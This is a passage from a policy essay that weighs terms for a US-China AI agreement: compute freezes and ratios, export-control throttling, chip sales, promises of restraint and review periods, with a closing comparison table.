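The plan would leave the two countries tied in what their models can do, but not necessarily in how much compute they have. Astral Codex Ten describes joint control over where chips go but gives no ratio for dividing them between the countries. If each kept its present stock, 14 million H100-equivalents for the leader and 2 million for the follower, the leader could run seven times as many copies of an equally capable model. That could matter a lot once AI does most of the work in an economy. In one example from the post, the American economy grows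 by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%. If they start at the same size, the American economy is about nine times as large after ten years. To address this, the plan would confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor. Monitoring would let China see that it was falling behind, but only a limit on growth or a transfer of compute would prevent it.

AI Futures Project argues that a leader has reason to accept a tie because its lead is worth less than it seems. It doesn't expect the winner of a race to be far ahead, or to use its lead to slow down. Washington would have to be persuaded of this, and the plan mostly assumes that it is. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy needs. He reports that the plan's authors give it a 3 to 15% chance of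 happening, and give the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk is the same every year, the agreement has slightly worse than even odds of lasting from 2029 to 2040.

The rising ceiling also needs a rule for when to raise it. A forum essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that real agreements narrow what the parties can later bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does. Plan A might only give the two governments better information for the same contest of strength. A simple rule would keep the ceiling in place until both agree to raise it, but that would give each side a veto, and whichever side gained from delay would be tempted to use it.

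Some readers object more to the open research. In the comments on AI Futures Project's launch post, one commenter fears that researchers will find and publish a method efficient enough to create superintelligence on modest hardware, though the plan does include measures to slow such discoveries. Another participant points out that if only the two governments shared the research, both would know of any such method and could run it in secret. A supporter of the plan prefers a variant called Plan A*, which lets methods improve but heavily restricts the supply of chips, and guesses that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years.

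AI Futures Project expects auditors to trace 98.5% of existing chips. The untraced 1.5% of the stocks above would be 30,000 H100-equivalents for the follower and 210,000 for the leader. The follower could complete the example training run on its hidden chips in about ten months. AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project of this relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, assuming methods don't improve too fast. It wants the agreement to achieve its purpose before then.

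The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter breaches, an adaptation of nuclear deterrence in which each side threatens the other's data centres. The leader has more to lose because it has seven times as many chips. But after an exchange of attacks, most of the chips either side had left would be hidden ones, so both have a reason to hide some.

### Throttling

Both drafts assume that China will prefer an agreement to the race. Goldstein and Salib would have the United States make the race look worse to China. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests an exchange in which China slows down and the United States refrains from throttling it.

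Compute is the most direct thing to limit, and the American rule of 16 November shows roughly how much leverage there is. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to any overseas data centre that lets a Chinese company use more than about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's compute and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

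The earlier extension of Gan's model shows how such a threat could work. A freeze in the model gives the follower 0.23 of the control and the leader 0.77. If both believe a race carries a 15% risk and see no cost savings from a pause, a follower that expects to grow fourfold a year wants at least 0.38 and refuses. If the threat of throttling cut that expectation to 2.6-fold, the follower would settle for 0.20, and both sides would sign. If the threat cut it to 1.5-fold, the follower would be even more willing, but the leader would want 0.84 and refuse, because a leader that is pulling away has less reason to stop.

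China also has to believe the threat, and it can retaliate. In 2025 the two countries escalated their trade restrictions and then negotiated to remove them. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that Washington then held back new export controls, even over Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the truce. Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries* (2025) notes that the October 2025 deal delayed China's curbs on exports of rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need. A year later the United States was still asking for more rare earths, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*. A threat to trade in general would invite retaliation where China is strong. A threat limited to compute is safer, and the November rule shows that Washington will sometimes carry one out. ChinaTalk doubts, however,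 that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

China must also believe that the throttling would stop once it signed. The November rule came into force without an accompanying offer, so China now bears some of the effects whether or not it negotiates. The United States could still offer to lift the rule. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. But a longer lead helps an agreement only if the leader is willing to trade some of it away, which it has no obligation to do.

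Throttling would probably speed up China's self-reliance a little. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes how scarce compute makes Chinese companies choose between better models now and protection from sanctions later, and a new threat strengthens the case for protection. But Beijing is already trying hard to become self-reliant, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ ανοίγει τον δρόμο της Nvidia προς την Κίνα*, expects China to do everything it can to depend less on American chips even if it can still buy them. If he is right, throttling can't add much to that effort, but an offer to stop throttling is also worth less to Beijing. Throttling gives the most leverage in the next few years, while Huawei makes only a few percent as much AI compute as Nvidia. That leverage could easily get China to negotiate but not to sign, since Chinese officials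 already suspect that safety talks are a form of containment.

### Paying in chips

The United States could instead offer the follower compute in exchange for a freeze. It has already made this concession for money. Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026) recounts that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China for 15% of the revenue. In December it approved sales of better chips for 25%, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). The Institute for Progress estimated that H200 sales could cut the following year's American compute advantage from about tenfold to fivefold at most. That is a large concession, and The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that the United States got little for it.

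An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so selling one million to a follower with 2 million H100-equivalents would change a ratio of 14 to 2 into 14 to 3. The leader can't take the chips back if the follower breaks the agreement. It could deliver them in instalments, each after a successful inspection, or rent them out from data centres abroad and cut off access after a breach. A follower would prefer to own the chips because the leader could cut off access to rented ones. China's reluctance to buy H200s suggests that it would want something more useful to its own industry, such as high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking machines, which the leader would be much less willing to sell.

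### Ratios that change

Letting both sides expand at a fixed ratio would keep the leader ahead. China is likely to dislike that for the same reason it would dislike a freeze in place. Japan's navy came to resent its ratio in the same way. A schedule that narrows the gap might satisfy both sides. If the leader stays at 10 units of compute and the follower's ceiling starts at 3 and rises by 20% a year, the ratio falls from 3.3 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1 after four years. With a 35% annual rise, the follower draws level in the same period.

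Under this schedule, the leader stops growing while its rival continues to grow. In return it stays ahead for four years, whereas under an immediate equal ceiling a follower growing 2.6-fold a year would catch up in about 15 months. The leader might be tempted to withdraw late in the fourth year, just before it loses its lead. A long notice period would at least give the follower time to prepare, though the leader would have the same time.

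Any ratio also needs an agreed starting point. ChinaTalk estimated China's compute in two ways, from the supply of chips and from the needs of Chinese models, and both gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips rented abroad. It claims the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of ten. If the leader has 14 million, the ratio is 5 to 1 by ChinaTalk's estimate and 7 to 1 by Epoch AI's count of 2 million chips in China. A treaty that set the ratio at 7 to 1 might require China to give up 800,000 chips on the first day, or to stop renting them.

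The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects all such limits. It argues that counting and capping AI like a class of weapons is a mistake, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the real competition is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. This is a fair objection to a cap on capability, but a weaker one to a cap on compute, because chips are among those inputs and inspectors can count them.

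### Sharing the benefits

Scher and colleagues would reward members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Plan A goes further and offers other countries data centres on their territory and a share of future wealth from AI. Both offers face the commitment problem, because a leader that hosts the best models can cut off a rival later. Data centres on the follower's soil are harder for the leader to take away, but easier for the follower to seize and use for a breakout.

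Published research and open models are the only benefits here that the leader can't withdraw, but they are also the most useful to a secret programme. Sharing finished products such as medicines would avoid that trade-off, though a government worried about its security might not see a new drug as fair exchange for accepting second place in AI.

### A promise not to use the lead

A follower might tolerate a permanent gap if it were sure the leader would never use it to threaten the country's survival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. They consider the difficult case in which it already has AI that could overwhelm its rivals, and they see two approaches:

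- *Costly signals* make a promise expensive to break or show that the government means it. A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example, and lose credibility at home and abroad by breaking the promise.
- *Foreclosure guarantees* are steps that make it very difficult, or impossible, for the leader to overwhelm its rivals.

Costly signals have two weaknesses here. First, an aggressive government could fake restraint until it was strong enough to stop caring about the penalty. In Gan's units, where bare survival is worth 1, taking over the follower's 0.23 share of control would be worth 0.92 before allowing for risk, so the penalty would have to be about as large as the value of survival. Embarrassment would not be enough, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained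 by it. Second, governments change, so Beijing could learn little about the next president's intentions from a promise the current one made sincerely.

Patell and Guest suggest firmer measures, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that govern models' behaviour, and changing who in government can authorise the models' use. These measures help only if rivals can check the models, which raises the access problems described earlier. The most ambitious ideas, including systems that automatically degrade, depend partly on technology that doesn't exist.

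A freeze would make a promise of restraint easier to believe, because the leader's power would grow more slowly and a penalty that matters today would keep mattering. China also doesn't need to be certain of the promise. It may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, and it may expect to catch up eventually, so the promise would only have to hold until then. American critics might call such a promise an undue concession. Patell and Guest reply that it would benefit the United States by making a preventive war less likely, and that the country sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory during the Cold War. The promise would require little of the leader, so it probably couldn't replace chips or a better ratio. It would be more useful as an addition to them, especially for the period after a freeze ends.

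### Short terms and reviews

A short term reduces what the follower gives up, because it doesn't have to stay behind permanently. But the work a freeze is meant to allow may take much longer. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that governments can always shorten a long agreement. The greater worry in Astral Codex Ten is that agreements decay. The two START treaties lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

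Renewable terms could combine the two approaches, but the parties would need to decide in advance what happens if a review ends without agreement. If the freeze lapsed, each side would spend its last months preparing to race, as the superpowers feared when they considered a short extension of SALT. If it continued, the leader could refuse every change and keep the follower in second place. Alternatively, the follower's ceiling could automatically start rising towards the leader's. This would give the leader a reason to negotiate before the deadline and the follower a reason to keep to the freeze until then. The follower might refuse to discuss anything else, but the leader could limit that risk by making the rise conditional on clean inspections.

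A review could also adjust the compute ceiling to account for better methods and shorten the time inspectors have to report a breach. Gan found that an agreement can hold longer when both sides do matched safety research, which is a reason to require it from both.

Some specialists would start with much less. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations and with export controls off the table. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", which he also calls modest. Such steps avoid disputes about the lead because they don't limit either side, and they could give the two governments some practice before a harder agreement. Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building.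 Even these steps are going slowly. In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the emergency channel for AI incidents, which officials had discussed in September, was not yet working.

The terms can be combined. For example, a short freeze in place followed by a rising ceiling for the follower keeps the leader ahead for a time, then lets the follower catch up. The last column of the table covers only the extra checking each term requires.

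| Term | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Difficulty of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze in place on compute | Keeps its lead in chips | Leader stops growing | Medium: declared chips are easy to count, hidden ones hard to find |
| Low equal ceiling on training, with limits on research | Keeps its better existing models | Leader can't build better ones | Very high: inspectors must watch chips and researchers |
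| Rising equal ceiling on capability | Safer progress, and more chips to run its models | A tie in what models can do | Very high: tests are imprecise and secret models hard to find |
| Fixed ratio with growth | Keeps its relative lead | More compute each year | Medium to high: the starting count is disputed |
| Follower's ceiling rises to equality | Several more years ahead | Equality by a known date | Medium to high: the limits change every year |
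| Chip sales | Revenue, and something to bargain with | Compute it keeps | Low for sales, higher for later resale |
| Rented compute | Can cut off access after a breach | Compute without building data centres | Low to medium: the provider sees the customer but may not see the final user |
| Published research and open models | Sees the follower's work too | Faster catch-up that nobody can reverse | High: companies may hold results back |
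| Promise of restraint | Lower risk of preventive war | Some protection while behind | Very high: it concerns future intentions |
| Lifting the threat of throttling | Follower's agreement to slow down | Steadier access to chips | Low for published rules, higher for their enforcement |
| Short term with review | Can leave or adjust the limits | Second place is not permanent | Low for the dates, high for judging progress at the review |
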